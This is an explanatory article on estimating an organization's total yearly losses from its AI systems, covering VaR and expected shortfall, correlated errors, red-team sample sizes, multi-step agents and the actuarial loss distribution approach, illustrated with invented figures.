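# Quantifying aggregate risk across an organization's AI systems

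## What is an organization's total exposure to AI failures?

Aggregate AI risk is the combined loss that all of an organization's AI systems could cause over a set period, usually a year. Companies and public bodies use AI to answer customers, approve claims, pay invoices and write software, and they mostly assess these systems one at a time. Estimating the total takes more work because small losses accumulate, one rare loss can exceed years of small ones, and a fault in a component that several systems share can make them fail together. Banks and insurers were estimating yearly totals for fraud, processing mistakes and lawsuits long before they used AI, and the terms they used also apply to AI.

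Bankers call these losses operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the international standard for the capital that banks must hold against it, defines it as losses from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal costs but excludes damage to reputation and bad strategy. The standard's list of loss types has no entry for AI, but it includes model errors, system misoperation and vendor disputes, so most AI failures already fit an existing entry.

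The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, also encourages banks to assess model risk both model by model and in aggregate as sound practice, since shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models wrong at once. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the revision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. The guidance therefore gives banks that run many language-model systems a general principle but no method for assessing their aggregate risk.

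### What the board is asking for

A hypothetical company runs 20 AI systems that each make 500,000 decisions a year, for a total of 10 million. A decision here is an output that takes effect, such as an approval, a reply to a customer or a payment. All 20 systems run on one supplier's large language model, the type of AI that generates text and powers chatbots. The board asks how much the company could lose in a year from failures of these systems.

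Suppose the company had ten years of records to answer from. These figures are invented too:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from AI failures ($ million) | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 23 | 4 | 3 |

The expected loss is the average over all possible years, which on this list is $6 million. It is the right figure for a budget but a poor guide to any particular year, because the loss was lower in seven of the ten years and almost four times as high in year 8.

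Value-at-risk (VaR) is the yearly loss that the company exceeds only with a stated small probability. With ten years of losses, 20% is a convenient choice, and the 80% VaR is then $7 million, because exactly two years were worse, with losses of $9 million and $23 million. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated share of years. The 80% ES is the average of those same two years, $16 million. VaR doesn't reflect how large the losses above it are. If year 8 had cost $63 million instead of $23 million, the VaR would still be $7 million, but the expected loss would rise to $10 million and the ES to $36 million.

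Definitions of ES differ slightly and can give different results on a short list of losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the standard definition, the average of VaR over every level from the stated level up to 100%, which gives the $16 million above. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may be deployed, averages all losses at or above the VaR, which also includes the $7 million year and gives $13 million. The two definitions agree on a smooth curve of possible losses.

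As Nagaraj and Lee explain, a lender builds expected loss, the average, into its prices and provisions, and holds capital against unexpected loss, the gap between that average and some very high loss. For credit, the Basel rules set the high loss at the 99.9% level, which losses exceed in one year out of a thousand. Ten years of records are too few to estimate that level, and AI systems of this kind have not existed for ten years. Analysts therefore construct the distribution of yearly losses, mainly with the loss distribution approach, which estimates the number of loss events and the cost of each one separately and then combines them. Srivastava would allow a VaR or ES only where somebody can defend that distribution. Otherwise, the board should get a stressed loss, which is the cost of a severe but plausible scenario, with its assumptions listed and no probability attached.

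Across 20 systems, expected losses can be added together, but VaR and ES generally cannot. Suppose two systems each lose $10 million in two years out of ten and nothing in the other eight. Each has an expected loss of $2 million and an 80% VaR of zero, since losses exceed zero in only two years out of ten. If their bad years never coincide, the company loses $10 million in four years out of ten, and the 80% VaR of the pair is $10 million, even though the individual VaRs sum to zero. The ES of a pair never exceeds the sum of the individual ES figures, and here it is $10 million for each system and $10 million for the pair. If the bad years always coincide, the pair loses $20 million in two years out of ten, its ES doubles to $20 million, and its VaR drops back to zero.

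The expected loss of the pair is $4 million either way. Srivastava states that expected losses can be added even if they aren't independent, as long as nobody counts a loss twice, but that dependence matters for everything beyond the mean. A company whose 20 systems all use one supplier's model can therefore add up their average losses, but it can't use simple addition to work out its total loss in a bad year.

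### Five quantities called "exposure"

An organization's exposure, loosely defined, is whatever it stands to lose, regardless of how likely the loss is. Specialists use more specific terms. Nagaraj and Lee's counterpart for an AI agent is its "blast radius", the records, accounts or dollars that one action can reach. The Federal Reserve's guidance uses "model exposure", which together with a model's purpose determines how closely a bank should watch it. Srivastava's list is the most useful for a total because it separates five quantities that a board report could easily confuse. The right-hand column applies them to one of the company's 20 systems, which handles refund requests. All figures in that column are invented.

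| Quantity | What it covers | Refund system, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Total business exposure | Everything the activity puts at risk, with AI or without | 800,000 requests worth $40 million |
| AI-influenced exposure | Cases where the system's output influenced the decision | 500,000 requests worth $25 million |
| Affected decisions | Decisions that a failure touched, whether or not harm followed | 5,000 |
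| Harmed decisions | Decisions where the failure led to harm | 1,000 wrong payments costing $50,000 |
| Incremental loss | Loss with AI minus loss under a stated alternative | $20,000, if clerks would have lost $30,000 |

An organization can have $25 million exposed to an AI system and lose $20,000 from it in the same year, so its exposure is 1,250 times its loss. As Srivastava writes, "Nominal exposure is not a loss estimate." The exposure figure is still useful because it caps what the system could wrongly pay out if every decision went wrong, though it does not cap the legal costs that might follow.

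The checks between the system and the payment account for the drop from 5,000 to 1,000. A harmful error is a wrong decision that passes these checks and causes a loss. Several harmful errors can count as one loss event. The Basel Committee has banks group all losses with one root cause into a single event, and gives the example of a security breach after which many customers suffer fraud and the bank has to reimburse them. If one badly worded instruction to the refund system produced all 1,000 wrong payments, the company had one loss event that year, costing $50,000.

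The last row depends on an estimate of what the company would have lost without the system. Incremental loss can be negative. If clerks would have lost $80,000 on the same requests, the system saved the company $30,000. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) bases its method for calculating the return on AI investment on this comparison. For each scenario, it subtracts the expected yearly loss with AI from the expected yearly loss under the current process, then sums the differences. A positive total means less risk, the reverse of Srivastava's sign. A fraud detector, for example, may reduce losses from the crime it catches but add losses from threats the old process never faced, such as poisoned training data. The company needs evidence for the baseline, and could get some by sending a random share of refund requests to clerks and comparing the results. A manager's memory of the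 old process would be weak evidence.

The board needs the incremental loss row to decide whether to use AI at all. To judge whether the company can survive a bad year, it needs the full loss row, because the company has to pay the whole $50,000 regardless of what its clerks would have done.

### Why ratings do not add up to a total

Many organizations rate the risk of their AI systems as red, amber or green, or on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of estimating it in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) attributes this partly to how undeveloped AI measurement still is. Careful ratings can at least rank systems by risk, but problems arise when someone tries to combine 20 of them.

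Ratings of this kind are ordinal. They rank red as worse than amber but don't specify by how much. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale, and that replacing "high" with 3 doesn't change this. PTCOG (2026), a Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group report on safety checks in radiation treatment, raises the same objection to multiplying three ordinal ratings into a priority number or averaging them across raters.

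A risk matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example about fuel spills rated on an American military risk matrix. One leak loses an ounce five times an hour, and another loses 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small leak's severity is rated negligible, so its overall risk is rated medium and the weekly leak's high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A matrix can similarly underrate an AI system that very often makes mistakes that each cost little.

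More elaborate scores have the same problem. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) rates 29 groups of AI vulnerability on a scale from 0 to 1. It bases likelihood on how often each kind of incident appears in the public AI Incident Database, and impact on judgments about severity. It multiplies the two, passes the product through a curve, and gives the result a weight of 35%. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the setting: social sensitivity, level of governance, technical exposure, deployment environment, and the risk left after safeguards.

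For a general-purpose public chatbot, those five ratings contribute about 0.438 to a group's score before likelihood is counted, so the two of the 29 groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438 each. Adding those two scores gives 0.876, which is higher than the 0.770 of the highest-scoring group, discriminatory outcomes, and falls in the band that the scheme labels "Critical".

Muhammad and colleagues do not propose adding scores. They built the scheme to rank problems for attention, and it may work for that. Averaging the scores would not give a board a total either, because 20 systems that each score 0.770 have the same average as one such system, while their combined expected loss could be 20 times as large. The formula also has no term for the number of decisions, so a chatbot that answers 500 people can get the same score as one that answers 500,000. The scheme includes a simulation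 that reports a 90th percentile, which resembles a VaR but is a percentile of the score, produced by varying the ratings slightly, rather than of losses in dollars.

Someone has to assign a loss to a rating before it can be added to a total. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for tracking AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, but its only data are ratings. Anyone who wants to act on those ratings must first specify what harm means in the relevant domain.

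### Whose losses the total counts

Once the figures are in money, the organization still has to decide which amounts to count. The Basel Committee's rules for banks offer a careful starting list. A bank counts direct charges and settlements, outside legal fees, repair costs and reserves set aside for the event. It leaves out insurance premiums and the cost of any improvements it makes afterwards, and it deducts insurance payouts and other recoveries only once it has received them.

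All of these are the bank's own losses. If an outside provider pays for a failure, the bank does not record the amount the provider paid. If a system fault overbills customers and the bank refunds them within the same accounting period, this is not an operational loss under the rules, even though the customers were temporarily without their money.

The gap between the company's recorded losses and the actual harm can be even wider. Suppose its refund system also turns down 2,000 valid requests of $50 each, and the customers give up. The customers lose $100,000, but the company records no loss. Compared with clerks who would have paid the refunds, the system appears to save money.

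Companies end up paying for some of the harm they cause to other people. Legal risk under the Basel definition includes fines, punitive damages and private settlements, so the customers' $100,000 could be added to the company's total if a regulator or a court became involved. How much of the harm the company pays for depends on who notices, who complains and what the law allows. The Basel definition leaves out revenue lost when customers quietly leave, but a company that is not a bank can estimate that revenue and include it.

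Other harms have no obvious price. Srivastava keeps a register of twelve kinds of consequence, including physical safety, privacy, discrimination, psychological harm and environmental damage, and refuses to convert the non-monetary ones into dollars or merge them into one score. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and that choosing one hides a value judgment in a constant. They add that a reserve works because a later payment can make up for lost money, whereas no payment can make leaked data secret again. This is a strong argument against using a money total to decide whether a system is acceptable, but a much weaker one against using it to decide how much cash to hold, since the company will pay its bills in cash whatever harm caused them.

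A total of AI failures also misses harm that involves no failure. Srivastava treats this as a separate pathway. A system can meet every requirement and still hurt people, for instance by correctly applying an unfair refund policy. Touzet and colleagues, who write about the most advanced models, include risk to society at large for a similar reason. They give less weight to the general standard ISO 31000 because it deals with risk to an organization's own objectives. The board's papers should list the refund system's 2,000 wrongly refused customers as a count of people, next to the dollar total but not included in it.

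## How do decision volume and error rates turn into losses?

Four numbers determine what an AI system's everyday mistakes cost in a year: how many decisions it makes, the share that are wrong, the share of wrong decisions that pass the checks and do harm, and the average cost of each harmful error. In an invented example, another of the company's 20 systems approves supplier invoices for payment. It makes 500,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them, or 5,000, wrong. The checks stop 98% of these errors, and the other 100 do harm. At an average of $500 each, they cost the company $50,000 a year, or ten cents per decision. If all 20 systems had the same figures, the company would lose $1 million in an average year.

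In this invented example, the company's losses averaged $6 million a year over ten years, so the other $5 million would have to come from rarer, larger events, which the loss distribution approach models separately.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates the expected loss per decision by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average cost of that harm. In its hypothetical example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through unchecked, the lender expects 25.5 harmful errors and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, the expected loss falls to $225,000, even though the model's error rate is the same. That reduction of $1,050,000 is about ten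 times what the lender would spend on reviewers who cost $100,000 a month.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the expected loss. The uncertainties multiply too. Srivastava works through a hypothetical 100,000 sessions in which the failure rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, the chance of harm after a failure is between 20% and 40%, and the cost is between $50 and $100. Each range spans at most a factor of three, but the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,000 to $12,000.

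The share of errors that pass the checks is easy to underestimate. Suppose the invoice system has two checks, one that misses 10% of errors and another that misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives the 2% above, but that is correct only if the checks miss errors independently. Srivastava's bounds for two such checks run from 0%, if they never miss the same error, to 10%, if the better check misses only errors that the other also misses. At 10%, the company would have 500 harmful errors a year and lose $250,000. Checks can also change the average harm from the failures that remain. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, a limit on payments cuts the share of failures that do harm from 80% to 1%, but the average harm rises from 60 to 70 currency units because the cases that still get through are the larger ones.

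### How predictable the yearly number is

Suppose each invoice decision has a 0.02% chance of becoming a harmful error, independent of the others. The standard deviation of the yearly count, which measures how much it varies around its average, is then the square root of 500,000 × 0.0002 × 0.9998, or about 10. In about 95 years out of 100, the company would have between 80 and 120 harmful errors and lose between $40,000 and $60,000.

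High decision volume makes the annual number of harmful errors more predictable. A system that made only 5,000 decisions a year at the same error rate would average one harmful error a year, but would have none in more than a third of years. If all 20 of the company's systems made independent errors, they would produce an average of 2,000 harmful errors a year with a standard deviation of 45, so the annual loss would rarely differ from the expected $1 million by more than $45,000.

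Decisions by one system are not fully independent, though, because they rely on the same model, prompt and data. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the effect for a language model that answers one question many times, and the same algebra applies to harmful errors. If a system makes *n* decisions, each with a chance *q* of harmful error, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always turn out the same way), then

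variance of the yearly count = *nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Each decision contributes its own variance, *q*(1 − *q*), and each pair of decisions contributes *r* times that amount. There are about 250 billion pairs among 500,000 decisions, counting each pair in both orders, so even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the total variance. If *r* is one in ten thousand, the bracket equals 51 and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 71, while the average stays at 100.

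| Correlation between two decisions | Standard deviation (harmful errors) | Independent decisions with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12 | 333,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 83,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 9,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 224 | 1,000 |

In Bay and Yearick's picture, correlated decisions behave as if the system drew a hidden error rate at the start and then made each decision independently at that rate. A correlation of one in ten thousand means that the invoice system's harmful-error rate averages 0.02% but typically moves up or down by about 0.014 percentage points, or 70% of its average, from one year to the next. A new invoice format, a model update or a wave of fraud could plausibly cause a shift that large. Extra volume does little to reduce this variation, because at this correlation the error rate over any number of decisions varies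 at least as much as it would over 10,000 independent ones.

The standard deviation alone does not determine how bad a bad year could be. Bay and Yearick note that the formula still holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, as long as *r* is the average over all pairs. Very different patterns can therefore share the same *r*. Each of these invented patterns has an average of 100 harmful errors and a standard deviation of 71:

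| Pattern | Ordinary year | Bad year | Frequency of bad years | Cost of a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate alternates between low and high | 29 | 171 | 1 in 2 | $85,000 |
| An occasional year goes badly | 93 | 804 | 1 in 100 | $402,000 |
| One batch of 5,000 invoices succeeds or fails as a whole | 99 | 5,099 | 1 in 5,000 | $2.5 million |

Even a 99.9% VaR would miss the failed batch, because it happens less than once in a thousand years. To estimate losses in its worst years, the company has to know why its errors cluster as well as how much.

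### One loss event or thousands

If the batch of 5,000 invoices failed, the Basel Committee's root-cause rule would count the losses as a single $2.5 million event. The result depends on how broadly an analyst defines a cause. A definition as broad as "the model makes mistakes" would put every harmful error the system ever made into one event, while one as narrow as the exact wording of each invoice would make every error a separate event. A workable test is to count losses as one event if a single specific repair, such as correcting a prompt, restoring a price list or withdrawing a software release, would have prevented all of them. Errors that would each have needed a different fix are separate events.

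Counting a failure as one event or as many does not change what the company has already lost, but it changes the forecast. An expected loss of $50,000 a year could come from 100 events of $500 each (high frequency, low severity) or from one event of $50,000 (low frequency, high severity). If events occur independently and at random, a loss of $150,000 is practically impossible with an average of 100 small events a year, because it would take 300 of them. With an average of one large event a year, the company would lose nothing in 37% of years and at least $150,000 in 8%. An analyst who records one failure as thousands of separate events and treats them as independent will badly underestimate the worst years.

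On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after releasing trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. To illustrate their formula, Srivastava and Sah divide this loss by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and by a 90% chance that a failure does harm, and conclude that the release had a 98% chance of failing. This calculation treats one actual loss as if it were an average. Forecasting losses requires knowing how often a firm's releases go wrong, and a single accident does not reveal that.

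The case is better evidence about severity, which for this kind of failure depends on how fast the system acts and how long it takes someone to stop it. If Knight's losses built up evenly, it lost almost $10 million a minute, and stopping the system after five minutes would have kept the total near $50 million. The invented invoice system makes only about 1,370 decisions a day, but if a faulty release made 10% of them harmful, the company would lose about $68,000 a day, more than its ordinary errors cost in a year.

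How an insurance contract defines an event affects how much of a loss the insurer pays. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to consider specifying "unifying factors for aggregation clauses", meaning the shared features that turn many losses into one claim. If the company's policy covers losses above $10,000 per event, it would collect nothing for 100 separate errors of $500, but $40,000 if a common cause made them one event. A cap on the payout per event could have the opposite effect, because the company might receive one capped payment for several large losses instead of a payment for each.

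### What a test without any harm can show

The company can estimate its error rates by testing each system before launch. Suppose it runs the invoice system on 3,000 realistic invoices, with all the checks in place, and finds no harmful errors. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 5% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only rates above 0.1%. Over a year's 500,000 decisions, a 0.1% rate would produce 500 harmful errors and $250,000 in losses, five times the company's estimate. To rule out rates above its estimate of 0.02%, the company would need to test about 15,000 invoices without finding a harmful error.

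Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean test result supports a lower harm rate. She compares two models on 520 test prompts, one with half the other's harm rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce no harmful answers, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result is almost no evidence. By Kaur's formula, the company would need about 23,000 trials without a harmful answer to favor a rate of 0.01% over 0.02% by ten to one.

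These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Kaur lists representative test inputs as a condition separate from sample size, so a larger test does not make up for unrealistic invoices. Repeated or reworded cases also add less information than the same number of new ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark found that the ten ratings carried about as much information as one or two independent ones. If the company's 3,000 trials were 300 invoices run ten times each, they might carry only as much information as 300 independent trials. The clean test would then be consistent with a harmful error rate of 1%, or 5,000 harmful errors a year. For the same reason, the company would gain little by asking one model ten times whether an invoice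 looks right.

A supplier's published results may be even harder to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers and found that their counts measured different things. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of trials or a rounding rule, some attempts may still have succeeded. The audit covered one early document per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

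The company can estimate its harmful-error rate with fewer trials by separately measuring how often decisions are wrong and how often the checks miss an error. A sample of 3,000 ordinary decisions should contain about 30 wrong ones, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If the company then plants 3,000 errors, it should find that about 60 get past the checks. Multiplying the two rates gives a harmful-error rate near 0.02%, with a standard error of about a fifth of that, whereas 6,000 direct trials would probably turn up only one or two harmful errors. Srivastava would count human review as reducing risk only if tests with planted errors measure its effect at a realistic workload, since a reviewer with 20 invoices to check may catch errors that one with 400 would miss. The planted errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones.

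Testing all 20 systems narrows the estimate of the total more than testing any one of them. If each system passed 3,000 clean trials, adding up the 20 separate upper limits would give a limit of 10,000 harmful errors a year. Pooling the 60,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.005% on the average rate, or 500 harmful errors a year across the company. But pooling requires independent trials, which is a doubtful assumption when all 20 systems share a language model.

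The company could also forecast beyond the size of its test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behavior, rather than only recording whether it did. The paper found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and its forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested. The company would need to forecast for only 167 times as many queries as its 3,000 trials. But the method forecasts only the model's outputs, so the company would still have to work out how many of the bad ones its checks would stop and what the rest would cost.

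### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as looking up an order, changing a record and sending a payment. If each step has a chance *h* of causing harm, the chance that a step is harmless is 1 − *h*, and the chance that all *T* steps are harmless is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

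Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for an agent that takes up to 12 consequential steps in a customer session. If each step has a 0.4% chance of causing harm, 4.7% of 12-step sessions include a harmful step. Doubling the number of steps to 24 raises this to 9.2%, slightly less than double, although Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk when *h* is small.

The formula matters for the yearly total because a rate per step is easy to confuse with a rate per task. Suppose the invoice system became an agent that took 12 steps per invoice, with a 0.02% chance of a harmful error at each step. About 0.24% of invoices would then go wrong, or 1,200 a year instead of 100. An analyst who multiplied the rate per step by the number of invoices would understate the harmful errors by a factor of twelve.

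The formula also counts a session with five harmful steps the same as a session with one, so it gives the chance of harm but not its size. Srivastava and Sah note that an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone notices, which makes harmful sessions both more likely and more expensive. Reviewing the agent's work more often shortens *T* and limits both effects.

### When every factor gets worse at once

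Multiplying averages gives the correct loss only if each average covers the right cases. The share of errors that pass the checks has to be averaged over errors rather than all decisions, and the cost has to be averaged over harmful errors. Averaging over the wrong cases gives a very different result when the same conditions make a system err more often, weaken its checks and raise the cost of each mistake.

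Fraud can do this. Suppose 2% of the invoices sent to the company's system are fraudulent and written to get past it. The figures are again invented, and the rates for ordinary invoices are unchanged.

| | Invoices | Error rate | Share passing the checks | Cost per harmful error | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 490,000 | 1% | 2% | $500 | $49,000 |
| Fraudulent invoices | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | $2,000 | $400,000 |
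| All invoices, each factor averaged over invoices | 500,000 | 1.18% | 2.36% | $530 | $74,000 |
| All invoices, each factor averaged over the right cases | 500,000 | 1.18% | 5.05% | $1,507 | $449,000 |

The actual loss is $449,000, six times the estimate from averaging each factor over all invoices. The averages are too low because fraudulent invoices are 2% of the total but account for 17% of the errors and two-thirds of the harmful errors. A company could easily make this mistake with planted errors. If it planted them in a random sample of invoices, 2.36% would get past the checks, compared with 5.05% of the errors its system really makes.

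Nagaraj and Lee simulated the same problem for an agent that handles customer sessions. They ran 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, without safeguards, and let an attacker interfere in 3% of them. An attack raised the chance of financial harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, which gives a 91% chance of at least one harmful step in the session. It also cut the share of harm that the firm could detect and undo from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the amount within the agent's reach by 2.5. The expected loss per session was $1,775 when the calculation kept each session's factors together, compared with $838 when it multiplied their separate averages.

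The gap was wider among the worst sessions. Attacks occurred in only 3% of all sessions but accounted for 98% of the costliest 1%, and one session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, 210 times the average. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, and the twofold difference between $838 and $1,775 depends on how much they assumed an attack would change each parameter. A firm that faced fewer or weaker attacks would have a smaller gap. The direction of the error is more reliable than its size, because separate averages underestimate the total whenever the conditions that make harm more likely also make it more expensive.

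## How does the loss distribution approach estimate a year's losses?

The loss distribution approach (LDA) estimates a year's total loss from the number of loss events and the cost of each. Because a company can estimate these separately, it can study years worse than any it has had, with many events, one very large event or both.

Insurers faced this problem first, because they know neither how many claims will arrive nor how large they will be. *Operational VaR* (Böcker and Klüppelberg, 2005) traces the method, which actuaries call the collective model, to Filip Lundberg's 1903 work on insurance risk. Banks adopted it about a century later, after losses such as the £625 million hidden by a trader in Singapore, which caused the British merchant bank Barings to collapse in 1995.

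Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), in *Loss Distribution Approach for operational risk*, set out the method for banks while working at Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank. The Basel Committee was then drafting Basel II, its second set of capital rules, and it mentioned the LDA only as a possibility for the future. The final rules let banks build their own models, as long as these captured very large losses and measured VaR at the 99.9% level over one year. The Committee did not prescribe a method, but the LDA became the most popular one. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) surveyed 42 banks and found that nearly all of them modeled frequency and severity separately. By 2016 the Committee had turned against bank-built models as too complex and too hard to compare, according to Euromoney's *What is operational risk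 and how was it addressed?*

Banks apply the LDA separately to each combination of business line and event type. Basel II defines eight business lines, such as commercial banking, and seven event types: fraud by insiders; fraud by outsiders; employment disputes and workplace injuries; faulty products and improper treatment of clients; damage to property; technology failures and other interruptions; and mistakes in carrying out transactions. Together they form a grid of 56 cells, each with its own frequency and severity.

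### The model and its assumptions

Within one cell, the yearly loss *S* is the sum

*S* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*N*</sub>

where *N* is the number of loss events in the year and each *X* is the cost of one event. Both the number of terms and the terms themselves are random. If *N* is zero, so is the loss.

The standard model assumes that the costs of events all come from the same distribution and are independent of one another and of the number of events. The root-cause rule makes it more plausible that costs are independent of one another, because a thousand wrong payments with one cause enter the sum as a single *X*. Fraud can link the number of events to their cost, because a wave of attacks can make events both more common and more expensive, and the model then underestimates the worst years.

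Under these assumptions, the expected loss is the average number of events times the average cost. The variance has two parts:

variance of *S* = (average of *N*) × (variance of *X*) + (variance of *N*) × (average of *X*)²

The first part comes from not knowing how much each event will cost, and the second from not knowing how many events there will be. If every one of the invoice system's harmful errors cost exactly $500, the first part would be zero. With an average of 100 independent errors a year, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be √100 × $500, or $5,000. For rare, severe events, the first part is usually much larger.

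### How many events

Most banks in the Basel Committee's survey used the Poisson distribution for frequency. It describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate, and its only parameter is that rate, λ (lambda). The chance of exactly *k* events in a year is

λ<sup>*k*</sup> *e*<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

Suppose each of the company's 20 systems has an average of one severe loss event every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. These figures and the cost figures below are invented. The expected total for the company is then 20 × 0.05 = 1 severe event a year. If the systems fail independently, the total count also follows a Poisson distribution, with λ equal to 1. Systems that share a language model may well not fail independently, but independence is the simplest starting point.

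A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts often vary more than that. The usual alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which Böcker and Klüppelberg describe as a Poisson distribution whose rate is random, like the hidden error rate that makes the invoice system's mistakes cluster. Both rows of this table have an average of one event a year, but the negative binomial has a variance of 2.

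| Severe events in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Negative binomial | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Under the negative binomial, the company has more years without any severe event, and it has four or more about three times as often.

### How much each event costs

The survey found much less agreement about severity, with banks using a very wide range of distributions. A common one is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows the normal bell curve. Suppose the company's severe events have a median cost of $1 million and a sigma of 1.5, where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Moving up one standard deviation multiplies the cost by *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5, and moving down one divides it by the same factor. About two-thirds of events therefore cost between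 $220,000 and $4.5 million.

The average cost of a severe event is the median times *e*<sup>σ²/2</sup>, or $3.08 million, and 77% of events cost less than this. A few very expensive events pull the average up to about three times the median. Since the company expects one severe event a year, its expected annual loss from severe events is also $3.08 million.

The generalized Pareto distribution gives very large losses more weight. The chance that an event costs more than *x* is

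(1 + ξ*x*/β)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

where β sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. Analysts like it because of a theorem: for a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow this formula more and more closely as the threshold rises. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes how to use it for the tail alone, with the recorded losses themselves standing in for the distribution below the threshold.

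The lognormal and generalized Pareto distributions can give similar costs for ordinary events but very different costs for extreme ones. Here both have a median of $1 million, the lognormal has a sigma of 1.5, and the generalized Pareto has ξ and β equal to 1 (with costs in millions of dollars).

| Chance that one event costs more than | Lognormal | Generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
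| $10 million | 1 in 16 | 1 in 11 |
| $100 million | 1 in 930 | 1 in 101 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 490,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

A value of 1 for ξ is plausible. Böcker and Klüppelberg cite an analysis of bank losses from 2001 that put it between about 0.6 and 1.5. If ξ is 1 or more, the average cost is infinite, so neither the expected loss nor ES exists. No company can pay out more than it has, so a model with an infinite average needs a cap on losses before anyone can use its results in a budget.

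Frachot and colleagues suggest checking a severity distribution against the largest loss on record. They fitted a lognormal and a generalized extreme value distribution to Crédit Lyonnais's theft and fraud losses, and standard tests of fit did not clearly favor either. They then calculated how likely an equally long future record was to contain a loss larger than any so far. The probability was 25% under the lognormal and nearly 100% under the generalized extreme value distribution, and they concluded that the second distribution greatly exaggerated extreme losses. Before anyone has seen either record, the probability should be 50%, because the largest loss is equally likely to fall in either period. A result of 25% is unremarkable by that measure, but near-certainty is a reason to doubt the distribution.

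### Simulating the year many times

Few combinations of frequency and severity have an exact formula for the total, so analysts usually calculate it numerically. The simplest way is Monte Carlo simulation, which invents a large number of years at random. For the company's severe events, it goes like this:

1. Draw the number of events for one year from the Poisson distribution with an average of 1.
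2. For each event, draw a random number *z* from the standard normal distribution and set the cost to $1 million × *e*<sup>1.5*z*</sup>.
3. Add up the costs to get that year's loss.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 100,000.
5. Sort the 100,000 yearly losses from smallest to largest. The 99% VaR is the 99,001st, the 99.9% VaR is the 99,901st, and ES at either level is the average from that position upwards.

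One simulated year might have no events and cost nothing. Another might have two events, with *z* equal to 0.3 and −1.1, and cost $1.57 million + $0.19 million = $1.76 million. A third might have a single event with *z* equal to 2.5 and cost $42.5 million.

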